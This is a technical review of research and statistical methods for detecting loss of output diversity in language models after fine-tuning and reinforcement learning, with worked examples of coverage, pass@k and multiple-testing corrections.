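Even a second sample from the same source will not cover the first one completely. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) therefore split their human responses in half. They used one half as the reference, then measured how much of it the other half covered and how much an equal number of model responses covered.

LLM Coverage and the In-Boundary Rate use a single radius ε, set to the median distance from a human response to its 15th-nearest neighbour in the reference half. LLM Coverage is the share of reference responses that have a model response within ε, and corresponds to recall. The In-Boundary Rate is the share of model responses that have a reference response within ε, and corresponds to precision. Unlike the radii used to compute recall, ε doesn't shrink when a model's outputs contract, because it depends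 only on the human sample.

One task was to think of uses for a rope. In a small illustration, the human answers are "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". The model answers are "lasso cattle", "create a swing" and "use it as a lash". Every human answer except the belt matches a model answer, so coverage is 3/4. Every model answer except the lash matches a human answer, so the In-Boundary Rate is 2/3.

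Yang and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at temperatures 0.3 and 1.0. Besides the rope task, the models had to list ten unrelated words and write Harry Potter stories. The table gives averages over all the models and both temperatures.

| Task | Rate inside boundary, models | Same, humans | Coverage, models | Same, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.944 | 0.900 | 0.352 | 0.889 |
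| Unrelated words | 0.977 | 0.930 | 0.386 | 0.894 |
| Harry Potter stories | 0.966 | 0.899 | 0.467 | 0.885 |

The models' responses fell inside the human boundary more often than other people's did, but they covered at most about half as much of the human range. The gap in coverage was largest for unusual human responses. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage on the rope task from 0.208 to 0.495 and reduced the In-Boundary Rate from 0.971 to 0.917.

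The human baseline makes these scores much easier to interpret, but they still depend on the radius. On the rope task, average model coverage was 21% of the human figure with a small radius, 40% with the standard one and 60% with a large one. The finding that models cover less than humans is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap.

Stories within ε of each other may still have little plot in common. Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of nearest neighbours. For the rope task, they rated 77% of the covered pairs as clearly similar, compared with 23% of the uncovered ones. For the Harry Potter stories, they found clearly similar events in only 32% of the covered pairs and 11% of the uncovered ones. The human texts in this task were excerpts from a fan fiction site, while the models wrote complete short stories, so part of the gap may come from the difference in format.

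An analyst can use the same design after fine-tuning by replacing the people with the reference model. Two samples from the reference model set the baseline, and a sample of the same size from the tuned model has to match it.

### Rare responses

All of these coverage measures are less reliable for rare responses. A response with probability p is absent from n independent samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for a 1% response and 300 samples. If the tuned model never gives the response in 300 samples, the analyst can be fairly confident that its probability is now below 1%, but not that it has disappeared. With 100 samples, that limit rises to about 3%. With 20, it is about 14%, so even a response that used to make up a tenth of the output could be missing by chance.

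The problem is worse when the analyst looks for any missing response. Suppose each of 50 responses has a probability of 1% under the reference model. Even if fine-tuning changed nothing, 300 samples from the tuned model would miss two or three of them on average, and at least one about 92% of the time. A list of "lost" responses therefore needs to be compared with the responses missing from a second sample from the reference model.

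Small reference samples also lower precision, because they miss some kinds of response that the reference model already produces, and those responses then look new. The Good-Turing estimate gives the approximate size of this effect. If 12 of 100 reference responses are each the only one of their kind, the missed kinds make up about 12% of the reference model's output, so about 12% of an unchanged model's responses would look new.

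Detecting a partial loss of a rare response requires many samples. A simple comparison of counts at the 5% significance level needs about 4,700 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one response has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. If the response is a short fixed string and the analyst can obtain the models' token probabilities, computing its probability under both models directly takes much less computation.

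## Studies of diversity before and after post-training

Post-training turns a pre-trained model, or base model, into an assistant, usually by combining supervised fine-tuning with preference or reward training. One such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards responses that a model of human preferences scores highly. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, found that RLHF reduced variety both among responses to one prompt and between responses to different prompts. Later studies sampled many more models or followed diversity from one training stage to the next.

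### Sameness within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations and put 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each question 50 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For the 25 models covered in detail, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

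Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Sampling more randomly increased diversity only a little. At temperature 2, with a rule that drops tokens much less likely than the top one, 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

These figures don't show how much of the sameness comes from post-training, because they don't compare models before and after tuning. Some similarity is also inevitable when all the answers address the same question. Random pairs from the whole pool had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this is not a fair baseline for answers to one prompt. They say it is unclear what causes the similarity between models, and suggest shared training data or text generated by other models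 as possible causes.

### Where Olmo 3 lost diversity

Tracing the loss to a stage requires checkpoints from the whole training process, which the developers of the Olmo 3 models released. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of these checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. They belong to three lineages with the same base model:

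- Think models first learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) followed, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.
- Instruct models started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning. They went through the same three kinds of training, but with supervised examples from more sources and without the reasoning steps.
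- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. There are six, with different rewards or training lengths.

The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6, using about 500 prompts for most tasks, and removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring diversity. Their main measure was semantic diversity, the average cosine distance between the embeddings of two responses to the same prompt. This equals 1 minus the kernel version of the collision probability. They also computed a length-adjusted count of distinct word sequences, a score for how much responses contradict each other, and the Vendi score.

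The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective responses for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. On the story task, a measure based on counting word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories had become more varied in wording but more alike in meaning, so an analyst who measured only wording would have concluded that the model's outputs had become more diverse.

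Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and concluded that this did not restore diversity. Their results support this for most tasks other than summarization. Without reasoning, the semantic diversity of the final Think model's summaries rose from 0.161 to 0.323 for Reddit posts and from 0.091 to 0.220 for one set of news articles. The news summaries also got much worse, with the share that a judge model preferred to the reference summaries falling from 98% to 50%.

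The stage at which diversity fell is clearer than the reason. Karouzos and colleagues link the Think models' large early loss to having only two teachers. Supervised tuning can instead widen outputs when the examples are varied enough. But the Instruct lineage differs from Think in more than its data. It began from a model that had already narrowed, so its 38% loss is the net result of a 62% loss and a partial recovery. Isolating the effect of the number of teachers would require training the same base model twice and changing only that number.

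The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but this result is also hard to interpret because most of them had improved very little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning may have preserved diversity partly because it changed these models so little.

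Since all four are measures of repetition, they can't show whether the base model would also have given Think's responses.

### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

A model's responses usually become less varied when it stops making mistakes, because wrong answers add variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic diversity on tasks with checkable answers, once for all responses and once for correct responses only. They treated a fall in diversity among correct responses as genuine narrowing and attributed the rest of the loss to fewer wrong answers.

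Suppose a prompt asks for a prime number below ten, and any two different answers are a distance of 1 apart. Diversity is then the chance that two answers differ.

| Model | Answers, all equally likely | Diversity, all | Diversity, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2, 3, 5, 7 and the wrong answers 1, 4, 6, 8 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Filtered | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Narrowed | 3, 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

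The filtered model lost 0.125 of its overall diversity and none of its diversity among correct answers, so quality control explains the entire loss. The narrowed model lost 0.375 overall and 0.25 among correct answers, so genuine narrowing accounts for 0.25/0.375, or two-thirds, of its loss.

This ratio can exceed 100%, so it is not always a true share. If a model still gives the four wrong answers half the time but always gives 7 when it is right, its overall diversity falls by only 0.1875, while its diversity among correct answers falls by 0.75. The ratio is then 400%. It can be read as a share only when the model has also become more accurate.

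Here are the results for the base model and the final Instruct model, with the ratio calculated from the rounded figures:

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Genuine narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
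| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

(The paper's text gives 38% as the genuine part for MBPP, but 38% appears to be the part due to quality control.)

The correct-only figure uses only prompts for which a model gave at least two correct responses. The base model solves fewer problems, so its figure comes from an easier set, and some of the apparent narrowing could come from this difference. The HumanEval row is the least reliable because the paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another. Still, a comparison of program structure also found little narrowing on HumanEval. The average structural distance between correct programs was 0.59 for both models, whereas on MBPP it fell from 0.93 to 0.69.

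Much of the lost variety doesn't matter to someone who needs one good answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56% for the base model to 93% for Think, and a judge model preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. But less variety makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points, to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think was still the better model, but its extra attempts provided almost no independent check.

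The case for quality control is weaker when a question has no correct answer. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, semantic diversity fell from 0.408 to about 0.09 in both supervised lineages. A fall this large could mean that viewpoints have disappeared, but Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures can't identify which ones. The models could also have kept the same viewpoints and expressed them in more similar ways.

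### Why reward training concentrates outputs

Many reward-training methods include a KL penalty, but it doesn't necessarily preserve variety. By the formula for the ideal result of such training, with rewards r and penalty strength β, the probabilities of two responses a and b satisfy

Q(a)/Q(b) = P(a)/P(b) × exp((r_a − r_b)/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to explain why outputs concentrate. With a weak penalty, small differences in reward can greatly change the relative probabilities of responses. If β is 0.001 and one response earns 0.01 more than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

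Equal rewards don't guarantee variety either, because they leave the ratio between two responses unchanged. Suppose a reference model gives correct answer A with probability 0.30, correct answer B with probability 0.01, and 69 wrong answers with probability 0.01 each. This gives about ten effective choices by the collision formula. If training removes the wrong answers and rewards A and B equally, A's probability becomes 0.97 and B's 0.03, which leaves barely more than one effective choice. Diversity among correct answers hasn't changed, so the split used for Olmo 3 would count the whole loss as quality control, even though a user would now see A nearly every time.

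Weakening the penalty further wouldn't make B more likely relative to A, since the ratio of 30 to 1 doesn't depend on β when the rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for good but rare responses. B would become as likely as A if its reward were β ln 30 higher, which is 0.34 for β = 0.1. In their experiments with language models and models that design molecules, this kind of adjustment increased diversity without reducing quality.

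Preference training can exaggerate majorities in the same way. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the effect for two responses that the reference model gives equally often:

1. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the first response. The usual model of preferences converts this into a reward gap of ln(p/(1 − p)).
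2. Dividing the gap by β and applying the exponential gives odds of (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) in favour of the first response.
3. If 80% of raters prefer it and β is 0.1, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

Even if only 60% of people preferred a response, the model would produce it about 98% of the time. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1.

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues say it does, because β controls both how varied the model is and how closely it follows the reference model. They propose separate settings for the two, so that a developer can increase variety without pulling the model back towards the reference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to maximizing average reward, and treats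 the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents collapse, because every response the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero.

The last argument is mathematically correct but offers little practical protection. In the rater example, the minority response keeps a probability of about one in a million, far below any practical threshold for counting it as part of the support. But the penalty doesn't make collapse inevitable. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that, with a suitable reward, the same training objective can exactly reproduce a distribution with two separate peaks.

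The formula describes the optimum of training with a KL penalty, but Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no such penalty. In the Instruct lineage, this stage nearly halved diversity among correct GSM8K answers, from 0.137 to 0.074. The formula implies that correct answers with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. Without the penalty, any mixture of these answers earns the full reward, so the model can stop producing the less common ones without losing reward.

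### Whether the base model could already solve the problems

The most direct dispute about subsets concerns mathematics and programming. After reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, a model usually solves more problems in one attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it can solve new problems or has only become more reliable on those the base model could already solve given enough attempts.

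Researchers study diversity before and after post-training with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers estimate this chance from n attempts, c of them correct, by calculating the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one.

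Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%, while the trained model solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Pass@k measures average accuracy when k is 1 and coverage when k is large, because a problem the model rarely solves then counts almost as much as one it nearly always solves. Choosing k is therefore like choosing the minimum probability that defines a model's support. At k = 128, a problem with a 1% success rate counts as solved about 72% of the time. But pass@k does not measure the variety of correct solutions, so a model that always gave the same correct solution to each problem would have a perfect score.

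*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of reversal in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when k, the number of attempts, was small, but the base models overtook them as k increased. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote that such training often improves single-attempt scores but worsens multiple-attempt scores.

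Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the much smaller AIME sample, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained one. Guessing can't easily explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

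Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models' output distributions. This implies that the problems a trained model can solve are a subset of those its base model can solve. Pass@k curves alone can't establish that, because they don't show which problems each model solves. A base model might solve 60 problems and its trained version 50, with only 40 in common. Testing the claim requires comparing the two sets problem by problem. Wu and colleagues did this in *The Invisible Leash* and found that the trained model solved fewer problems overall but still solved some that the base model did not.

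The Olmo 3 results don't settle the question either. Within 16 attempts, the base model solved 50% of the geometry problems and the final Instruct model solved 63%, but the base model might have matched that if given more attempts. One RL-Zero model trained on programming solved 90% of HumanEval problems within 16 attempts, compared with 14% for the base model. Part of the gain may come from learning to format programs correctly, since base models often give badly formatted answers when the prompt contains no examples.

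Another reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond the base model's. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training or better exploration might change the result. They also found that training on a stronger model's solutions could add new reasoning patterns.

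Any answer also depends on the number of attempts allowed, because even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. The claim that a base model can already solve a problem therefore needs a stated limit, such as 128 or 1,024 attempts. A trained model that solves fewer problems than the base model within that limit has lost coverage, even if it is more useful to someone who wants a single answer.

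### Default answers and answers on request

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning causes default collapse, in which a model's answers to neutral questions concentrate on one view, and steerability loss, in which the model loses the ability to express another view when the user requests it. A model may show default collapse without steerability loss.

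They fine-tuned the models themselves and varied the training, so they could attribute changes to the training more confidently than by comparing released checkpoints. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable choices, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

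Supervised fine-tuning produced default collapse early in the first pass through the data. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions, even on topics absent from training. With more training, they became worse at choosing the other side when explicitly prompted to. This ability declined later when they answered in their own words, and some models could still argue for a view after they had stopped selecting it in multiple-choice questions.

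An evaluation with only neutral prompts would detect the default collapse but not show whether the other view was still available. The result could also depend on the format, since a multiple-choice test would have suggested an earlier loss than a free-answer test.

In most cases where steering failed, the models also failed to identify which answer expressed the requested view, so they weren't simply refusing to follow the instruction. Dierking and colleagues then took the Llama models whose steerability had fallen to almost zero and briefly trained them to identify both views correctly. Steerability rose above 90% on held-out questions, while the models largely kept their trained defaults. The identification and steering prompts had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery. But the missing view was evidently easy to restore, even though the models had almost stopped giving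 it by default or on request.

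## How to combine tests in one evaluation

Dierking and colleagues would have missed part of the loss if they had used only neutral prompts. The choice of kernel, embedding or measure can hide a loss just as easily. An evaluation for narrowing therefore needs several tests, and the analyst has to plan how to combine them:

1. Fix the prompts, sampling settings, embedding, tests and tolerances in advance.
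2. Compare the reference model with itself to check the level.
3. Plant known kinds of narrowing in reference samples and measure power.
4. Sample the tuned model, then run an omnibus test, a repetition measure, precision and recall side by side.
5. Correct for the number of tests, and report the size of each change with an interval.
6. Compare the intervals with the tolerances and read the results as a pattern.

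### Decisions to make in advance

If an analyst tries many kernels on the final samples and keeps the one that separates them best, the test will reject far too often, according to *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021). To avoid this, analysts commonly choose the kernel on one part of the data and test on the rest, which leaves fewer responses for the test.

*MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) shows that analysts can choose a test's settings without splitting the data if the choice ignores which model wrote each response. They can therefore cluster the pooled embeddings or set a bandwidth from the pooled distances.

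Any step that uses the labels has to be repeated after every shuffle. In one analysis, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski subtracted each sample's mean only once, before shuffling. The original samples then had identical means, but most shuffled ones did not. They therefore presented the results as descriptive and did not treat the rejection rates as estimates of power. An analyst who wants to remove a change of style before testing for narrowing could easily make this mistake.

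### Trying the tests on the reference model

The level check needs many runs, because a test with a true level of 5% gives three or more false alarms in 20 runs about 8% of the time. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski saw three false alarms (15%) in one set of 20 comparisons between unchanged samples, but the rate was 4.6% across all 760 such comparisons with Gaussian kernels of fixed bandwidth. With 400 runs, the estimate is usually within about two percentage points of the true level.

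The two reference samples should differ in the same practical ways as the final samples will. If the analyst plans to sample the tuned model on another day or server, one reference sample should come from that day or server too. This check could have exposed the date that Gao and colleagues found in a chat template.

To measure power, the analyst plants narrowing in real responses:

1. Draw a large pool of reference responses to each prompt and group them into clusters.
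2. Take one sample from the pool at random.
3. Take another sample from the unused responses, but leave out one cluster entirely, or keep each of its members with probability 1/2.
4. Fill the gaps with other unused responses, since copies would add repetition.
5. Run every test, then repeat with new samples and other clusters.

At least one of these clusters should lie near the centre of the embeddings, because Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found the loss of central clusters especially hard to detect. The analyst should also sample the reference model at a lower temperature, which produces real text with a smaller range but may also change the typical response.

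The results show which changes each measure can detect. Suppose the planted change removes one of the reference model's ten equally common names and leaves the other nine equally common. The collision probability rises only from 0.100 to 0.111. With 100 answers per sample, a one-sided permutation test of the collision gap would detect this about half the time. Recall would fall to 0.9 almost every time, whereas an unchanged model would miss any of the ten names in only about 1 in 3,800 samples.

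If power is low against a change that matters, the analyst can collect more responses or try another embedding. Both are legitimate at this stage because nobody has seen the tuned model's responses yet. If power stays low, a later failure to reject will be almost no evidence that the change is absent.

### Why the omnibus test should not be a gate

One statistical advantage of running the omnibus test first, and looking at the other measures only if it rejects, is that every test can use the full 5% level. This holds if the analyst tests in a fixed order and stops at the first failure to reject.

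But the procedure then can't have more power than the omnibus test used as the gate. In Chen's experiment with photographs, density detected a 5% contraction in 96% of runs and KID in 6%. With KID as the gate, the analyst would have looked at density in at most 6% of runs.

Requiring a significant omnibus result first is also logically unnecessary. Two models with different collision probabilities must have different output distributions, so good evidence of increased repetition is evidence that the distributions differ, even when the omnibus p-value is large.

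*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes failures that none of the measures in use detects. Bajaj calls the blindness "incidental" if a suitable measure exists but nobody has deployed it. A gate has the same effect, because the analyst has the right measure but never looks at it. Bajaj cites Pandey's batches as empirical evidence of the problem, but they are simulated, so they can't show how often it occurs in practice.

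### Correcting for several tests

Suppose the omnibus test gives a p-value of .20, a test for increased repetition gives .004, and a test for reduced recall gives .03. With three tests, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 15%.

The meaning of the two smaller p-values depends on how the analyst computed them. Shuffling individual responses tests whether the output distributions are equal, whichever statistic is used. A small p-value for the collision gap from this test shows that the models differ, but it is not a proper test of whether repetition has increased. To test for increased repetition, the analyst should compute the p-value from the variation between prompts, as described below. The example assumes the p-values were computed this way.

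Holm's procedure gives an adjusted p-value for each claim:

1. Sort the p-values: .004, .03 and .20.
2. Multiply the smallest by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1. This gives .012, .06 and .20.
3. If any result is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match.

At the 5% level, the evaluation supports the claim of increased repetition but not the claim of reduced recall. Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false claim at or below 5%, even if the tests depend on each other. The simpler Bonferroni correction has the same guarantee, as *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) notes, but it multiplies all three p-values by 3, giving adjusted values of .012, .09 and .60.

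Other rules test only the joint null hypothesis that nothing has changed on any measure. For m sorted p-values, the Simes rule computes

p = min (m/i) p₍ᵢ₎

where the minimum is over i from 1 to m. The candidates here are 3 × .004 = .012, 3/2 × .03 = .045 and 3/3 × .20 = .20, so the result is .012. Simes has an advantage over Bonferroni when several p-values are moderately small. Three p-values of .04 give .04 with Simes and .12 with Bonferroni.

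The Simes rule is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. According to *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022), it is valid whenever the p-values come from jointly normal statistics with no negative correlations. Measures of narrowing may not meet this condition. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) gives a correction factor for any form of dependence. For three tests, the factor is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, which raises the combined p-value to .022.

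Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, proposed a rule that adds up transformed p-values:

T = Σ wᵢ tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π)

p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

The weights wᵢ sum to 1. The three transformed values are 1.4, 79.6 and 10.6, so equal weights give a T of 30.5 and a combined p-value of .010. Liu and Xie prove that the formula is a good approximation for extreme values of T under arbitrary dependence, and in their simulations it was most accurate for very small p-values. Long, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures*, found that under certain conditions the Cauchy test is at least as powerful as a test based on the smallest p-value. Their result applies as the number of p-values grows without limit, so it is weak evidence about combining three. When all the tests respond to the same shift, averaging the test statistics can work better.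 *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) shows that the most powerful test for two correlated normal statistics with equal shifts uses their average.

The Cauchy rule works poorly for one-sided tests of narrowing. If a model repeats itself more but gains coverage, the test for reduced recall might have a p-value of .999, which the rule transforms to −318. Combining this with p-values of .004 and .03 from two other tests gives about .996, which hides the strong evidence of repetition. The Simes rule gives .012 for the same three p-values.

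| Rule | Result in the example | What it supports | Assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | .012 repetition, .06 recall, .20 omnibus | Separate claims | None |
| Simes | .012 | Some change | Independence or positive dependence |
| Simes, corrected | .022 | Some change | None |
| Cauchy | .010 | Some change | None, but approximate |

### Combining kernels in the omnibus test

The omnibus test can itself combine several kernels, so the analyst does not have to guess which bandwidth suits the change. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) distinguishes methods that learn a kernel on separate data from methods that use a collection of kernels with jointly calibrated thresholds. Methods that use a collection suit small evaluations because they use every response in the test.

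Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, introduced MMDAgg, which rejects if at least one kernel gives a sufficiently extreme result:

MMD²ₖ > qₖ(1 − u wₖ)

Here qₖ(a) is the a-quantile of the shuffled results for kernel k. The weights wₖ are positive and sum to at most 1 (*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, 2023). The test uses a second set of shuffles to find the largest u that keeps the chance of any false rejection within the level α.

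Setting u to α would give a Bonferroni correction. With α at 5% and ten equally weighted kernels, each would be tested at 0.5%. But tests whose kernels have similar bandwidths tend to reject together, so MMDAgg can use a larger u. Ten identical kernels could each use the full 5%. Schrab and colleagues proved that the level holds for small samples, and in their experiments they saw no loss of power with as many as 12,000 kernels.

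The independent check by Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found 13 false alarms in 260 runs, exactly 5%. It also showed that the collection must include a suitable type of kernel. On one set of image embeddings, MMDAgg detected a rotation of the data in all 20 runs with its default Gaussian and Laplace kernels, but in only 5 with Gaussian kernels alone. The default version took about 16 times as long as a test with a single kernel. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) lists a faster variant, ACTT, which compresses the data.

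MMD-FUSE, the test of Biggs and colleagues, turns the results for r kernels into one number:

FUSE = (1/λ) ln[(1/r) Σ exp(λ Mₖ)]

Mₖ is the estimated MMD² for kernel k, divided by a measure of that kernel's typical size. FUSE is a "soft maximum" that lies between the largest Mₖ and the largest Mₖ minus ln(r)/λ. If three kernels give 1, 1 and 4 and λ is 2, FUSE is 3.45, much closer to the maximum of 4 than to the average of 2. The scale of MMD can vary greatly with the bandwidth (*Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing*, 2025), so without the division, one kernel could dominate simply because its values are larger.

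MMD-FUSE needs only one set of shuffles because it produces a single statistic. Biggs and colleagues report that it compares well with MMDAgg in power and computing time, but Radzikowski and Modrzejewski did not test it. Both methods combine values of MMD², so neither can distinguish narrowing from widening.

### One permutation for the combined score

Shuffling can also replace the assumptions behind the Simes rule. Biggs and colleagues highlight a theorem that a permutation test is valid for any statistic, including one that combines several measures. ZID calibrates its score this way. An analyst could do the same with the omnibus statistic, the collision gap, precision and recall:

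1. Compute every measure for the original labels and after each of w shuffles within prompts.
2. For each measure, rank the w + 1 values and convert each rank into a p-value.
3. Apply the Simes formula to the p-values from each arrangement, which gives w + 1 scores.
4. Compute the p-value as in any permutation test, counting the shuffles whose score is no larger than the original one.

If the original score is .012 and 7 of 999 shuffles score .012 or lower, the final p-value is (7 + 1)/(999 + 1) = .008. The test allows any dependence between the measures, because every shuffle preserves it. As Chen stresses, the whole score has to be recomputed for every shuffle.

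A small p-value from this procedure shows only that the output distributions differ for at least one prompt in the set. The analyst still needs Holm's procedure to claim that repetition rose or recall fell.

### Prompts as the unit of generalization

A permutation test on 40 prompts can reject the null hypothesis because of a large change on one prompt. The result is correct for those 40 prompts, but developers usually want to know about the many similar prompts that users will write. The analyst must then treat the prompts as a sample too.

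A bootstrap does this by resampling whole prompts:

1. For each prompt, compute the tuned model's collision probability minus the reference model's.
2. Draw 40 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the differences for the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 90% of the averages is a 90% interval for the change.

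To compute a collision ratio, the analyst averages each model's collision probabilities over the drawn prompts, then divides one average by the other. The analyst should draw prompts that share a template as a group, since they provide less independent evidence than unrelated prompts.

When the analyst resamples prompts, each prompt's responses must stay together, unaltered. If the analyst also resampled a prompt's 20 responses with replacement, two positions would contain the same original response 5% of the time, and a true collision probability of 0.1 would look like 0.145.

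To get a p-value, the analyst can swap the two models' complete sets of responses to each prompt with probability 1/2. A swap reverses the sign of that prompt's difference. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025) uses similar swaps with one output from each model per input. For the average collision gap, this procedure tests whether these per-prompt differences are centred on zero, if they are roughly symmetric.

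More prompts usually help more than more responses per prompt. Suppose the true change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.10, and sampling 20 responses per prompt adds a standard error of 0.06 to each prompt's estimate. With 40 prompts, the standard error of the average is √((0.10² + 0.06²)/40), or 0.018. If doubling the responses per prompt halves the sampling variance, the standard error falls only to 0.017. Doubling the prompts instead requires the same total number of responses and reduces the standard error to 0.013.

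### Claiming that a model has not narrowed

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski warn in their reporting protocol that "non-rejection is not equivalence". To claim that a model has not narrowed, the analyst must state how much narrowing would be acceptable and then show that the true amount is smaller. A non-inferiority test can rule out excessive narrowing, and an equivalence test can rule out excessive widening as well.

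Suppose a developer will accept a collision ratio of up to 1.10, which would reduce ten effective choices to about nine. The null hypothesis of the non-inferiority test is that the ratio is at least 1.10. The test rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level if the upper end of the 90% interval is below 1.10.

| 90% interval for the collision ratio | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.97 to 1.06 | No narrowing beyond the tolerance |
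| 1.02 to 1.07 | Narrowing, but within the tolerance |
| 1.04 to 1.19 | Narrowing, possibly beyond the tolerance |
| 0.94 to 1.22 | Undetermined |
| 1.14 to 1.31 | Narrowing beyond the tolerance |

An ordinary test would reject equality for the model with the interval from 1.02 to 1.07 but not for the model with the interval from 0.94 to 1.22, yet only the first model passes the check.

Richter and colleagues' betting test also has a tolerance, but its null hypothesis is that the change is acceptable, so failing to reject it doesn't show that the change is acceptable. Their methods of choosing a tolerance, such as measuring the effect of a different prompt, could still be useful. Richter and colleagues leave open how to set tolerances for several behaviours at once.

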